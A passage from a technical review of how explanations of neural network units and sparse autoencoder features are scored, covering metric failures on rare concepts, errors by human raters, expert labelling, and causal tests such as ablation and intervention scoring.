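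Five of the 18 metrics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and AUPRC. The F1-score combines precision and recall and always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all cut-offs. The table shows the average share of real units on which the score fell.

| Metric | Missing labels (%) | Extra labels (%) |
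|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99 | 100 |
| Cosine similarity | 99 | 99 |
| AUPRC | 96 | 99 |
| IoU | 94 | 100 |
| Precision | 46 | 100 |
| Recall | 99 | 0 |
| AUC | 95 | 59 |
| Accuracy | 24 | 70 |
| Pearson correlation, top-and-random sampling | 88 | 60 |
| Spearman correlation | 64 | 49 |

Cosine similarity passed both tests but has another fault. It is calculated like Pearson's r but without first subtracting each list's average, so it depends on the unit's average activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of bird-attribute units, cosine similarity's result on a later test dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other metrics' results did not change. Such a constant shift makes no functional difference to a network, because the next layer can cancel it.

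Random deletions and additions only crudely imitate real mistakes, which follow the meanings of words. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with real narrower and broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. They call the results essentially identical. The same metrics failed, but some failed less badly. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on active and inactive inputs, detected none of the random additions but 65 per cent of the real broader categories.

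### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Most of the failing metrics work well for common concepts but not for rare ones. Suppose a unit fires on exactly the ten photographs of pets in a set of 10,000. The correct labels give an accuracy of 1. If half of the ten labels are missing, the labels and the unit still agree on 9,995 photographs, so accuracy is 0.9995. With all ten correct labels plus ten wrong ones, it is 0.999. Accuracy barely changes because it counts the thousands of photographs that neither show a pet nor activate the unit. IoU leaves them out, so it falls to 0.5 in both cases (5 ÷ 10 and 10 ÷ 20).

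If an ideal unit fires on a share γ of the inputs, accuracy falls by γ ÷ 2 when half of the labels are missing and by γ when the number of labels doubles. Both drops approach zero as γ does, whereas IoU falls by 0.5 in both tests however rare the concept is. This difference matters especially for SAE features, which researchers train to fire rarely.

Top-and-random sampling causes a similar failure in Pearson correlation, which is otherwise one of the best metrics. Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the top 0.2 per cent of a unit's activations and 25 at random. An explanation that is too broad makes its mistakes on inputs that do not activate the unit, so only the random half of the sample can reveal them. If the extra labels make up a share γ of all inputs, the chance that at least one is among the 25 is

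1 − (1 − γ)²⁵

The formula gives 93 per cent for γ = 0.1, 22 per cent for 0.01 and 2.5 per cent for 0.001. In the simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues, the score fell in 92.8, 22.6 and 2.7 per cent of cases, so the formula accounts for almost all of the failures. When the score doesn't fall, it is usually because the sample contains no example of the mistake.

OpenAI's simulation scores use this kind of sampling. For the invented feature, "proper nouns" could score as well as "names of places" unless a person's name happened to appear in the random passages. Simulation pools tokens from many passages, so each sample is more likely to expose an error, but SAE features can be very rare. In an SAE with 131,000 features of which fewer than 60 are active at a time, the average feature fires on less than one token in 2,000. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the bias also explains why some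 of OpenAI's explanations had very high simulation scores but fairly low F1-scores in a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues.

Detection scores can have the same problem, although detection is not among the 19 methods that Oikarinen and colleagues analysed. Detection usually uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, so it estimates balanced accuracy. Suppose a feature fires on one passage in 1,000, and the explanation covers all of those passages plus an equal number of others. Only about one in 1,000 of the non-activating passages will wrongly match the explanation, so the expected score falls from 1 to 0.9995.

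Weighting the random inputs by how many others they represent would remove the bias, but it cannot reveal errors that are absent from the sample. Another remedy is to look for the errors directly. Huang and colleagues had a model write new texts that fit the explanation and measured precision by how many of them activated the neuron. They measured recall on existing texts and combined the two into an F1-score. For "proper nouns", the new texts would include people's names, and the score would fall because the feature does not activate on them.

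### Units with a known concept

A metric can pass both tests and still be poor at choosing between explanations, so Oikarinen and colleagues added a second comparison. They used units whose concept is already known, mostly from the last layer of a classifier, where each unit stands for one class. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate concept and checked whether the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones. The result is an AUPRC, where 1 means a perfect ordering and about 0 means guessing.

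Pearson correlation had the highest average score over ten set-ups, at 0.88. With top-and-random sampling it scored 0.66, slightly below recall at 0.67. Spearman correlation scored 0.09. It ranks all the inputs, and most of them neither activate the unit nor contain the concept, so the score depends mainly on a meaningless order. This problem doesn't rule out using Spearman correlation to compare automated scores with human ratings, because every item ranked there is an explanation that someone has judged.

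The averages don't show how much the scores depend on how close the wrong answers are to the right one. When the 1,000 classes of the image collection ImageNet were the only candidates, recall, top-and-random correlation and Pearson correlation all scored above 0.99 on one image model. Oikarinen and colleagues then added 400 broader categories, with an artificial unit for each. Recall fell to 0.08 and top-and-random correlation to 0.44, while Pearson correlation fell only to 0.94.

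The source of the labels matters too. Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the dataset's labels for the same 1,400 units with labels from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. The result for Pearson correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.70, and AUPRC became the best metric at 0.75. Most automated scores get their concept vectors from a model, so they may perform worse in practice than these tests with human labels suggest, even if the metric is sound.

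### SAE features and human attribute labels

Klotz and colleagues used human labels to compare whole SAEs. The labels came from two datasets. CUB contains bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as leg colour or breast pattern, and COCO contains everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of two image models. For each attribute, they looked for the feature whose activity best matched the labels by F1-score, counting any activation above zero as active.

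An attribute such as "striped belly" may be spread over several features, for example one for stripes and one for bellies. Klotz and colleagues therefore also allowed groups of up to three features. A program picks the best single feature, sets aside the photographs that feature accounts for, and looks for the feature that best matches the rest. It stops early if another feature would not improve the match. The groups consistently matched the labels better than single features.

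A large SAE has an advantage in this search because it has more features, so one is more likely to match the labels by chance. Klotz and colleagues measured this effect on SAEs with random weights and found that matching scores rose with size. They then subtracted the random-weight SAE's score from the trained one's to measure only the improvement over chance.

A feature can match a label even though it detects something else. If most birds with webbed feet are photographed on water, a feature for water will match the label "webbed feet". To find such cases, Klotz and colleagues had an image editor produce pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. If only the bird's feet changed, the feature for water would respond the same way to both pictures. The researchers kept 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, in which, for instance, a solid breast becomes spotted, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which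 the editor had removed one kind of object from one picture.

Their score for this test is the average change in the features matched to the added attribute, minus the average change in those matched to the removed one. Each group of features is either on (1) or off (0). If the group for "spotted breast" switches on and the group for "solid breast" switches off, the pair scores 1 − (−1) = 2. If neither changes, it scores 0. The edits are not perfect, and the researchers rejected about one in ten when they rechecked a sample of bird pairs that had passed their automatic filter.

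The two measures often disagreed about large SAEs. On the bird photographs, TopK, a common design, matched the labels increasingly well up to 2,048 features, but its score on the edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, three of the four designs eventually did worse on the edited pairs as they grew, while their matching scores stayed steady or improved. For groups of features, the correlation between the two measures across COCO SAEs was close to zero. Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs of moderate size and advise against relying on matching alone.

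The warning about matching is well supported, but the advice about size is less certain. CUB is a small dataset, and for two of the designs the larger SAEs reconstructed new photographs less accurately, which suggests that they had overfitted. The limit of three features per attribute may also disadvantage large SAEs, which tend to split concepts more finely. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features in one of their SAEs, half of the attributes used more than about five. 4,096 features is also very few for a language model SAE, so the best size for these datasets may be little help in judging SAEs with 131,000.

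### Constructed answers

Researchers can generate labelled inputs instead of collecting them. In CoSy, Kopf and colleagues feed an explanation of a unit to an image generator and compare the unit's activations on the generated images with its activations on ordinary photographs. They report two scores. One is the AUC, the chance that a random generated image activates the unit more than a random photograph does. The other is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the activations on the photographs.

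CoSy was tested on 50 output units in each of four image classifiers. Correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while random class names averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. The units responded slightly more strongly to generated pictures than to real photographs of the same class.

This shows that CoSy can reject a completely wrong explanation, but not that it can reject one that is nearly right. For the pets neuron, the prompt "dog" would produce pictures of dogs, all of which activate the neuron, so "dog" would score as well as "pet". In the missing-labels test, this form of AUC fell on only 53 per cent of units, and a score closely related to CoSy's second one fell on 60 per cent. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that this weakness is inherent in the method, which counts the ordinary photographs as examples without the concept even though some contain it. A metric for generated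 pictures therefore has to tolerate missing labels. They suggest pairing it with a measure of recall.

Kopf and colleagues then ranked three explanation methods on hidden units, which have no answer key. INVERT had the highest or joint highest AUC on five of six models, but it chooses its labels by maximising AUC. On the second score, CLIP-Dissect scored highest on five of the six. MILAN came last throughout, with AUCs between 0.44 and 0.65. Its descriptions were often phrases such as "white areas", which image generators struggle to draw, so some of its low scores may be due to the generator. Researchers still use the benchmark, for instance in *LINE* (2026), a paper on explaining units in image models.

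Another approach is to build the unit as well. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 small functions with known rules. An explainer can test these functions but not look inside them. Some operate on numbers or strings of letters. Others imitate neurons by having a language model, Vicuna, score how strongly a word relates to a hidden concept, such as road transport. Sixty of the functions respond to either of two concepts, which many real neurons also do.

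Schwettmann and colleagues checked the artificial neurons against lists of ten related words that people had written for each of 140 concepts. On average, the neurons returned 0.85 for words from their own concept's list and 0.08 for words from other concepts' lists. Some neurons did much worse. The one for hiking returned only 0.38 for its own words, and the one for "the relationship of an element to its class" returned 0.71 for unrelated words. An explainer that correctly described what these two neurons do could be marked wrong.

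A second model grades each written description by picking which of three examples fits it. One example comes from the function described and two come from other functions, so guessing succeeds a third of the time. This grading is lenient. GPT-4's descriptions of the string functions had a success rate of 0.82, compared with only 0.23 for its code for the same functions when Schwettmann and colleagues ran it. A vague description can be enough to rule out two unrelated examples, while code has to reproduce the output exactly.

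The best explainer in the study, an agent based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. Current models would probably do better, which makes strict grading more important. If most descriptions are roughly right, a test has to distinguish the exact ones from the rest.

### Concepts without labels and units that are too easy

The main objection to concept labels is that a unit may respond to something real that the labels do not name. Bau and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a unit matching a concept missing from Broden gets a low score, however clear the concept is to people. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own method and suspect that some unmatched features represent backgrounds or simple visual properties.

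The objection rules out calling a unit uninterpretable just because it matches no concept on the list. It matters less for a good match, which is still evidence for the concept however many others the list omits. Klotz and colleagues also partly answer the objection for SAEs. They trained simple classifiers to read the labelled attributes directly from the image models' outputs, and these did much better than any SAE. The outputs therefore contained the information, but the SAEs had not isolated it in a few features. That is a shortcoming for anyone who wants to find those attributes, even if the features represent other things well.

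Gaps in the list of concept labels matter least when researchers are testing a metric, because they need only some units whose concepts have labels. The arithmetic of rare concepts is also the same whether or not the concepts are named.

The objection that the known units are too easy is harder to answer. Training pushes an output unit, but not a hidden unit, to respond to exactly one labelled class. Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too strongly on their second comparison for this reason. Schwettmann and colleagues call their benchmark a test of "necessary, but not sufficient" abilities.

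Oikarinen and colleagues also ran the missing-labels and extra-labels tests on hidden units, 2,048 in one network and 512 in another, and largely the same metrics failed. They had no independent answer key for those units and took the label with the highest IoU as the correct concept, which gives IoU and the F1-score an advantage. Pearson correlation passed without that advantage, so the evidence for it is stronger.

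Researchers could make the known units harder to explain by adding together the activations of two output units, such as "dog" and "lighthouse". The combined unit would have two unrelated meanings, both known. If the two classes were equally common, "dog" alone would have an IoU of 0.5 and "dog or lighthouse" would have an IoU of 1. Precision would be 1 for both, and a score that depends on generated pictures would probably also give "dog" alone the maximum score.

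## How far the human labels can be trusted

A test against concept labels assumes the labels are right. When online workers supply them, each label is one person's answer to a question such as "Does this picture show a dog?", given in about a second for a third of a cent. Some answers are wrong, and how much they distort the test depends heavily on how rare the concept is.

### Errors by online raters

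Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, measured the error rate while looking for an affordable way to grade explanations of image units with human labels. They estimated the correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the explained concept across a whole dataset, rather than showing raters only the images that activate the unit most strongly, which measures recall alone. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, read an explanation and selected which of 15 images contained the concept, without seeing the activations.

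To find out how often raters are wrong, the researchers took ten units in ResNet-50 and had nine people rate each of 600 images per unit. The raters erred about 23 per cent of the time when judged against ImageNet's labels, though the paper's first version put the rate at 13 per cent. Inexperience is an unlikely cause, because the researchers accepted only people with over 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98 per cent. Some of the apparent errors may come from ImageNet's labels, which also contain mistakes, although the researchers picked classes that seemed fairly unambiguous.

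### What the errors do to a rare concept

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images show a concept and that a unit fires on exactly those 100. With perfect labels, the correct explanation has a correlation of 1 with the unit. The table shows how this correlation changes if raters make independent mistakes.

| Error rate and raters | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13%, one rater | 87 | 1,287 | 0.21 |
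| 13%, majority of three | 95 | 458 | 0.39 |
| 23%, one rater | 77 | 2,277 | 0.13 |
| 23%, majority of three | 87 | 1,330 | 0.21 |
| 23%, majority of nine | 97 | 346 | 0.45 |

The raters find most of the 100 images, but they have 9,900 chances to mark an image that doesn't show the concept. If p is the share of images with the concept and e is the error rate, raters mark a share m = p + e − 2pe of all images, and the correlation is

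r = (1 − 2e) × √(p × (1 − p)) ÷ √(m × (1 − m))

For a concept in half of the images, an error rate of 23 per cent would reduce the correlation only to 0.54.

Labelling errors also hide the differences between explanations, which is a worse problem than low correlations alone. With perfect labels, an explanation that covers the right 100 images plus 100 others would score 0.70, and the correct one would score 1. With one rater per image and 23 per cent errors, they would score 0.124 and 0.127 respectively, because raters already mark more than 2,000 images by mistake and another hundred hardly matter. Even with all 10,000 images rated, chance alone would move each correlation by about 0.01, several times the gap between them.

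The table also overstates the benefit of adding raters, because their mistakes are not independent. If they were, an error rate of 23 per cent could not produce a kappa above 0.29. The nine raters reached 0.395 on Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two people, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. The researchers also fitted a model in which each pair of image and concept has its own error rate. The fitted error rates imply that a rater is more likely to be wrong than right on about 12 per cent of pairs. Adding votes on those pairs only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

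### Choosing images and pooling votes

Collecting three ratings for each of 50,000 images would cost about $600 per explanation. Rating a random sample is cheaper, but in the example above, 16 per cent of random samples of 180 images would contain no images that show the concept.

*Beyond Top Activations* therefore uses importance sampling. The image-text model SigLIP first estimates how likely each image is to show the concept. The sampling then favours images that should contribute most to the correlation, which are those whose activation and estimated label are both far from average. Weights correct for the uneven selection, so an image with ten times its normal chance of being chosen counts one tenth as much. One draw in five is made at random from the whole dataset, regardless of SigLIP's estimates, so no weight can exceed five.

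This method needed about a thirteenth as many images for the same accuracy, but the reduction depends on how well SigLIP detects the concept. With 180 images per unit, the method cut the average relative error in the correlation from 68 to 9 per cent for concepts that SigLIP detected almost perfectly. For concepts on which SigLIP did little better than guessing, the error was 27 per cent with either method. Researchers most need human labellers for these concepts, because an automated scorer would also fail on them.

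The second technique pools the votes using Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior probability that the concept is present and updates it with each vote. At an error rate of 23 per cent, a "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.77 ÷ 0.23, or 3.35, and a "no" divides them by the same number. With a prior of 5 per cent, three "yes" votes out of three give a probability of 0.66, and two out of three give 0.15. These probabilities replace the ones and zeros in the correlation.

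A majority vote counts two "yes" votes out of three the same as three out of three, which produces many false positives when a concept is rare. Among the 10,000 images, about 1,250 would get exactly two "yes" votes, and only 41 of those would show the concept. Pooling with the 5 per cent prior raises the correlation in the example from 0.21 to 0.35 without extra ratings. In the paper's tests, pooling cut the number of ratings needed per image to about a third. Together, the two techniques cut the estimated cost of grading 1,000 explanations from about $90,000 to $2,160.

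### Which explanations scored best

The researchers spent the $2,160 testing five explanation methods on 100 random units in each of two image models. For each explanation, three people rated each of 180 images. The table gives correlations averaged over both models, first with a 5 per cent prior for every image and then with a prior that SigLIP sets for each image.

| Explanation method | Same prior for all images | SigLIP prior |
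|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| DnD | 0.085 | 0.104 |
| INVERT | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| MAIA | 0.072 | 0.112 |

Linear Explanations normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of several concepts, but in this study it could use only one. It still came first in both columns. The researchers think this is because it is the only method that fits the whole range of activations, while the others focus on the strongest ones. DnD and MAIA use language models to write free-form descriptions, which were sometimes very accurate but often too specific, and varied more in quality.

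The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain. With the same prior for all images, its advantage over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant on either model. The advantage became significant with the SigLIP prior, but this version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to choose its concepts. If SigLIP wrongly detects a concept in certain images, the method may choose that concept and the prior may then raise its score. Linear Explanations still ranked first when SigLIP 2 replaced SigLIP, but the newer model may share its predecessor's errors.

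Another test gives some independent support. The researchers used the explanations to find units that could recognise classes from three other labelled datasets. Linear Explanations found the best units on all three, though it led by only 0.001 AUC on one of them. The comparison did not include MAIA.

Rater errors are not the main reason all the correlations are low. When SigLIP supplied all the labels, Linear Explanations still had an average correlation of only 0.24 on one model and 0.30 on the other. Some units also respond to unrelated things, such as trains and invertebrates.

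In the validation test on ten units, SigLIP alone estimated the correlation about as accurately as 800 human ratings per explanation. The main study collected 540, so its human ratings were probably a less accurate reference than SigLIP until the researchers combined the two. Human ratings alone did best only when there were more than about 1,000. The test used ImageNet classes, which SigLIP recognises well, and human ratings could compare more favourably for less familiar concepts.

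### Who rates, and what they are asked

In many studies of SAE features, human raters answer a vaguer question than whether a concept is present. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers rate how interpretable the units of a small language model were. Some units were chosen at random, and others came from circuits, sets of units that the researchers had found to influence the model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". The crowdworkers rated SAE features as significantly more interpretable than neurons, and features from the circuits as more interpretable than random ones.

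Nobody can compute an error rate for the crowdworkers' ratings, because there is no correct answer to compare them with. The difference in ratings between two groups of units, such as neurons and features, is easier to trust than the ratings themselves, because crowdworkers who are generous to one group are probably generous to the other too.

Researchers who rate features understand the task better than other raters, but they may want a particular result. In a 2024 test of Gated SAEs, then a new design, the raters did not know which design each feature came from. The team that trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers rated its own features. Blinding keeps raters from favouring one design over another, but it does less to support a claim that most features are interpretable, because raters who hope that SAEs work can be lenient towards both designs.

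Care and knowledge both affect how well raters agree. When three of the researchers behind *Beyond Top Activations* rated images for the ten test units, their kappa was 0.774, almost twice that of the crowdworkers. The concepts were fairly unambiguous classes of object, so closer attention may explain much of the gap. In the main study, the crowdworkers' kappa was only 0.274 for one model and 0.191 for the other. Some of that disagreement came from the explanations. MAIA sometimes answered "Undetermined Selectivity", and a rater can't decide whether a photograph shows that.

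Experts are harder to replace when the concept is specialised. The researchers warn that crowdworkers may favour simple descriptions over accurate ones that require knowledge of a field. One of the clearest units in the study responded to Alpine ibex and mountain goats. A rater who cannot tell these animals from other goats might give "goat" and "Alpine ibex" the same labels, and the more precise explanation would then score no higher.

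### Reading the explanation first

Reading an explanation can change how a person interprets the evidence, making the explanation look better than it is. For example, someone who has just read "names of places" may take "Chelsea" in a passage about the football club to mean the London district, and count it as a match.

It can also make them look worse, as happened in *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). DECODE is an interactive tool for finding faulty explanations of SAE features. It shows 20 passages that activate a feature, explanations from three language models, and the explanations' fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. It also groups similar phrases from the three explanations so users can see where the models agree.

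Three researchers with one to three years of experience in interpretability used it on features of the language model Gemma-2-9B. Two studied the passages first and formed their own idea of the feature. The third read the grouped phrases first. For one feature, the third researcher read "missing", looked for that idea in the passages, found few matches and marked the explanations as inadequate. Looking again later, the researcher noticed that the passages expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. This researcher reversed two more decisions in the same way. The other two researchers showed no such effect.

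Kim and colleagues recommend that tools make people look at the evidence before the explanations. The advice is sensible, but it is based on the habit of one person, who may have differed from the others in other ways. Assigning the reading order at random would test it better.

### Patterns that people overlook

People notice some patterns more easily than others, even without an explanation to mislead them. One of the experts who used DECODE found surface patterns, such as shared word beginnings, easier to overlook than patterns of meaning. A rater who misses a surface pattern may call a clear feature incoherent, or accept an explanation based on meaning when the feature responds only to spelling.

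Other faults show up only when features are compared. One feature in the study fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". Another fired only on "state". Each looked clear and had an accurate explanation, but comparing them showed that the first feature covered the "sta" words with one arbitrary exception, "state". Most human studies present units one at a time, so their raters would have approved both.

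People's judgements of a unit also depend on the tools they use to examine it. Researchers who studied InceptionV1, an early image model, found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an informal essay offered as a working hypothesis, attributes this to the model's architecture and to weak interpretability tools that made the late layers look even less coherent. According to the essay, 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons are easily interpretable in a version with a better architecture but the same size and training data. Unless people judged both versions with the same tools and by the same standard, some of that difference may not come from the network.

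Predictive tests are less affected by changes in what people count as "easily interpretable". *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, uses detection and simulation, among other tests, to evaluate descriptions that AI agents write for neurons.

### Expert labels for a whole SAE

The DECODE study also shows how a few expert judgements can be used to label many features. Each expert spent about two hours sorting features into five categories: well-explained features, noisy features that respond to nothing coherent, concepts split arbitrarily between two features, missed surface patterns and missed contexts. The experts made 138 to 168 judgements each, and a simple classifier used them to label the rest of the SAE's 16,384 features.

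Cohen's kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.481 to 0.663. These figures are imprecise because the experts in each pair had both hand-labelled only 16 to 25 of the same features. The experts disagreed mainly about how strictly to judge whether a feature was well explained or noisy.

Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a reference set of 233 features. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1-scores of the five categories so that rare categories count as much as common ones. The experts' own judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the labels that the classifier added scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Each expert's full set of labels, including those the classifier added, scored about 0.4, barely above the 0.36 of a rule that used no human judgement and relied mainly on the automated scores.

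The rule and the experts made different kinds of errors, which the averages don't show. The rule identified only 10 per cent of the noisy features and labelled most of the other noisy ones as well explained, while the experts identified 67 to 87 per cent. But the experts missed more of the well-explained features than the rule did. Someone who wants to keep only trustworthy features would prefer the experts' errors.

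Combining all three experts' labels raised the score to 0.62. Most of this gain came from replacing the classifier's guesses with hand-made labels, which at least one expert had provided for every feature in the reference set. Only 33 features had labels from two or three experts, and voting on those corrected nine more labels than it made wrong. The combined score is no higher than single experts' scores on the features they had examined themselves, so the study is weak evidence that pooling experts' opinions improves the labels.

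Every passage the experts read activated the feature, so only the automated scores could reveal that an explanation was too broad. Two experts gave the scores little or no weight, and the third looked at them but never changed a decision because of them. One expert asked for a way to type in new text and see whether it activated the feature, which would let people search directly for overly broad explanations.

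One researcher decided every label in the reference set after consulting the label and reasoning of a language model, Claude Opus 4.8. The researcher did not see the experts' labels and had more time per feature, but the model's reasoning could have anchored their judgment, much as the grouped phrases anchored one expert's. Kim and colleagues accept that the set reflects one person's reading of the categories, so a score of 0.62 measures agreement with that reading and does not show who was right when the two differed.

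## Causal tests and the limits of human labels

More careful raters could avoid many of the errors in human labels, but this would not address Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people cannot judge faithfulness at all.

### Why human judgement cannot certify faithfulness

Spelled out, the argument has four steps.

1. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the process that produced the model's output.
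2. People who rate an explanation see the input, the output and the explanation, but not the process.
3. They cannot supply the missing part themselves, because people who understood the process would not need an explanation.
4. Their ratings therefore depend on how reasonable the explanation looks, which is its plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg extend the argument to labels that people prepare in advance. Such labels reflect what people think the model should rely on, so they are most misleading when the model is wrong. Suppose a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, while human annotators mark low income as the reason. An explanation that names the postcode is faithful, but scoring it against the labels would count it as an error. In Jacovi and Goldberg's own example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of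 it. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it.

The third step is too strong because people can understand part of a model, for instance by tracing how GPT-2 completes the sentence about Mary and John. The second step describes only one kind of study. Researchers can also run an experiment on the model and have people predict the result. For example, they might amplify the invented place-name feature while the model writes, then show people the description "travel" and ask which of three batches of text the model wrote with that feature amplified. The researchers know the correct answer because they ran the experiment.

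Jacovi and Goldberg identify a limit to this reply. Correct predictions show that an explanation captures the process only if two models that make the same predictions must also reason in the same way. That is false in general, since two programs can sort a list by different methods and return identical results. Interventions partly address this problem, because a description that predicts what happens when researchers change a unit has to be right about the unit's effects, though it may still leave out how the rest of the network produces them.

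### Putting predicted activations back into the model

Bills and colleagues proposed a causal test alongside simulation, and Atkinson and Feucht call it the study's gold standard. In ablation scoring, a scorer predicts a neuron's activations from the explanation, as in simulation. Researchers then run the model with the predictions in place of the real activations and measure how much its next-token probabilities change:

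ablation score = 1 − E[JSD(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x))] ÷ E[JSD(m(x, n = μ), m(x))]

Here m(x) is the model's normal output on a text x. m(x, n = s(x)) is its output when neuron n is given the predicted activations, and m(x, n = μ) is its output when n is given its average activation on every token. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for two identical sets of probabilities and grows as they become more different. E is the average over texts.

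If fixing the neuron at its average changes the output by 0.004, and substituting the predicted activations changes it by only 0.001, the score is 0.75. Perfect predictions score 1. Predictions that change the output as much as the constant average does score 0, and those that change it more score below 0.

Unlike a correlation, the ablation score isn't affected by errors that make no difference to the output. But it still tests only a description of the neuron's inputs. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

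Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, applied the same idea to a whole layer. They trained a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. The transcoder had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active at a time. Llama 3 8B read each feature's explanation and predicted its activation, which took 327 million predictions for 10,000 passages. When Paulo and Belrose put these predictions into Pythia, it predicted text about as badly as when they deleted the layer's output.

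The main cause was false alarms. Even if the predictor recognised 99 per cent of inactive features, it would wrongly mark about 327 features as active for every token, ten times the number that should be active. It actually recognised around 80 per cent, which means more than 6,500 false alarms per token. Keeping them to three per token would require 99.99 per cent accuracy on inactive features. Paulo and Belrose reduced the false alarms by rescaling each feature's predictions to match the distribution of its real activations, but this also removed many features that the predictor had correctly marked as active.

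Detection scores had some causal value in this experiment, since replacing the highest-scoring features did less damage than replacing random ones. A score can therefore rank explanations usefully even when none of them is precise enough to stand in for the network. Paulo and Belrose used one-sentence explanations and a small predictor. Current models would make fewer mistakes, but the same arithmetic would apply.

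### Describing what a unit does to the output

Intervention scoring grades a description of a unit's effects. Paulo and colleagues have the model write text twice from the same prompt, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scorer then reads each text and computes how probable the explanation is as a description of it:

S = E[log p(z | i) − log p(z | g)]

Here z is the explanation, i is the text with the intervention, g is the normal text, and E is the average over prompts. If the scorer gives "travel" a probability of 0.001 after the normal text and 0.008 after the text with the intervention, that pair contributes ln 8, or 2.08, to the average.

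A strong enough intervention makes any feature easy to describe. When Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) amplified a feature for buying things too far in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, the model repeated "purchase" over and over. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions of equal strength, measured by the average shift in the model's next-token probabilities.

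One of the features Paulo and colleagues studied made the model write words related to reputation, although its inputs had no simple description. Across features, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. The two scores graded different explanations of each feature, one of its inputs and one of its effects, so the correlation does not mean that fuzzing rewards false explanations. It does suggest that a low fuzzing score is a poor reason to call a feature uninterpretable. Paulo and colleagues compared their other scores with human ratings, but not the intervention score.

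Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed two ways to describe a feature's effects that need little compute. Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its internal activity into words, to find the words the feature promotes most directly. Token change amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and records which words gain or lose most. A language model then summarises the words.

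Each description was tested against both the feature's inputs and its effect on the model's output. For the input test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, a judge had to pick which of three sets of generated text came from amplifying the described feature, so random guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table gives pass rates for SAE features from one type of layer in Llama 3.1 8B.

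| Description written from | Input test (%) | Output test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 56.4 | 49.6 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2 | 48.2 |
| Token change | 25.4 | 53.1 |
| All three kinds of evidence together | 62.7 | 51.6 |
| All three descriptions joined together | 39.1 | 55.5 |

Each figure is accurate to about three points, so the output results for single methods hardly differ here. On most other sets of features, the output-centred descriptions led more clearly on the output test. Guessing also inflates these numbers. If the judge recognised some features for certain and guessed the rest, a pass rate of 50 per cent means it recognised only a quarter of them.

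Many descriptions that passed both tests still differed in content. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the activation-based description with the vocabulary projection for 100 such features and found them similar in 41 cases. Another feature fires mainly on sentences about business competition and promotes the idea of war, which makes sense given phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Describing only what activates this feature, or only what it promotes, would be misleading.

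The same study used human judges in a way that answers Jacovi and Goldberg's objection. Three graduate students did the output test on 100 features, and the researchers checked whether the language model could replace them. The check leaves out one student at a time and compares how well that student and the model each agree with the other two. The model won all three comparisons, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that it outperformed the students. But the check gives the model an allowance of 0.15, so the result shows only that it was an adequate substitute. The check also measures agreement among judges, but the correct batch is known for every feature, so the students' success rate would be more informative.

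Six students also rated how well descriptions of 100 features captured the features' inputs and effects. They ranked the methods in roughly the same order as the automated tests, except that vocabulary projection did slightly worse than expected on effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to notice small changes spread over many texts. If so, human ratings are less reliable for descriptions of a feature's effects than for descriptions of its inputs.

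### High simulation scores on stricter tests

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest evidence that a poor explanation can score well, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They randomly sampled 300 of OpenAI's explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which placed these explanations in the top 0.6 per cent.

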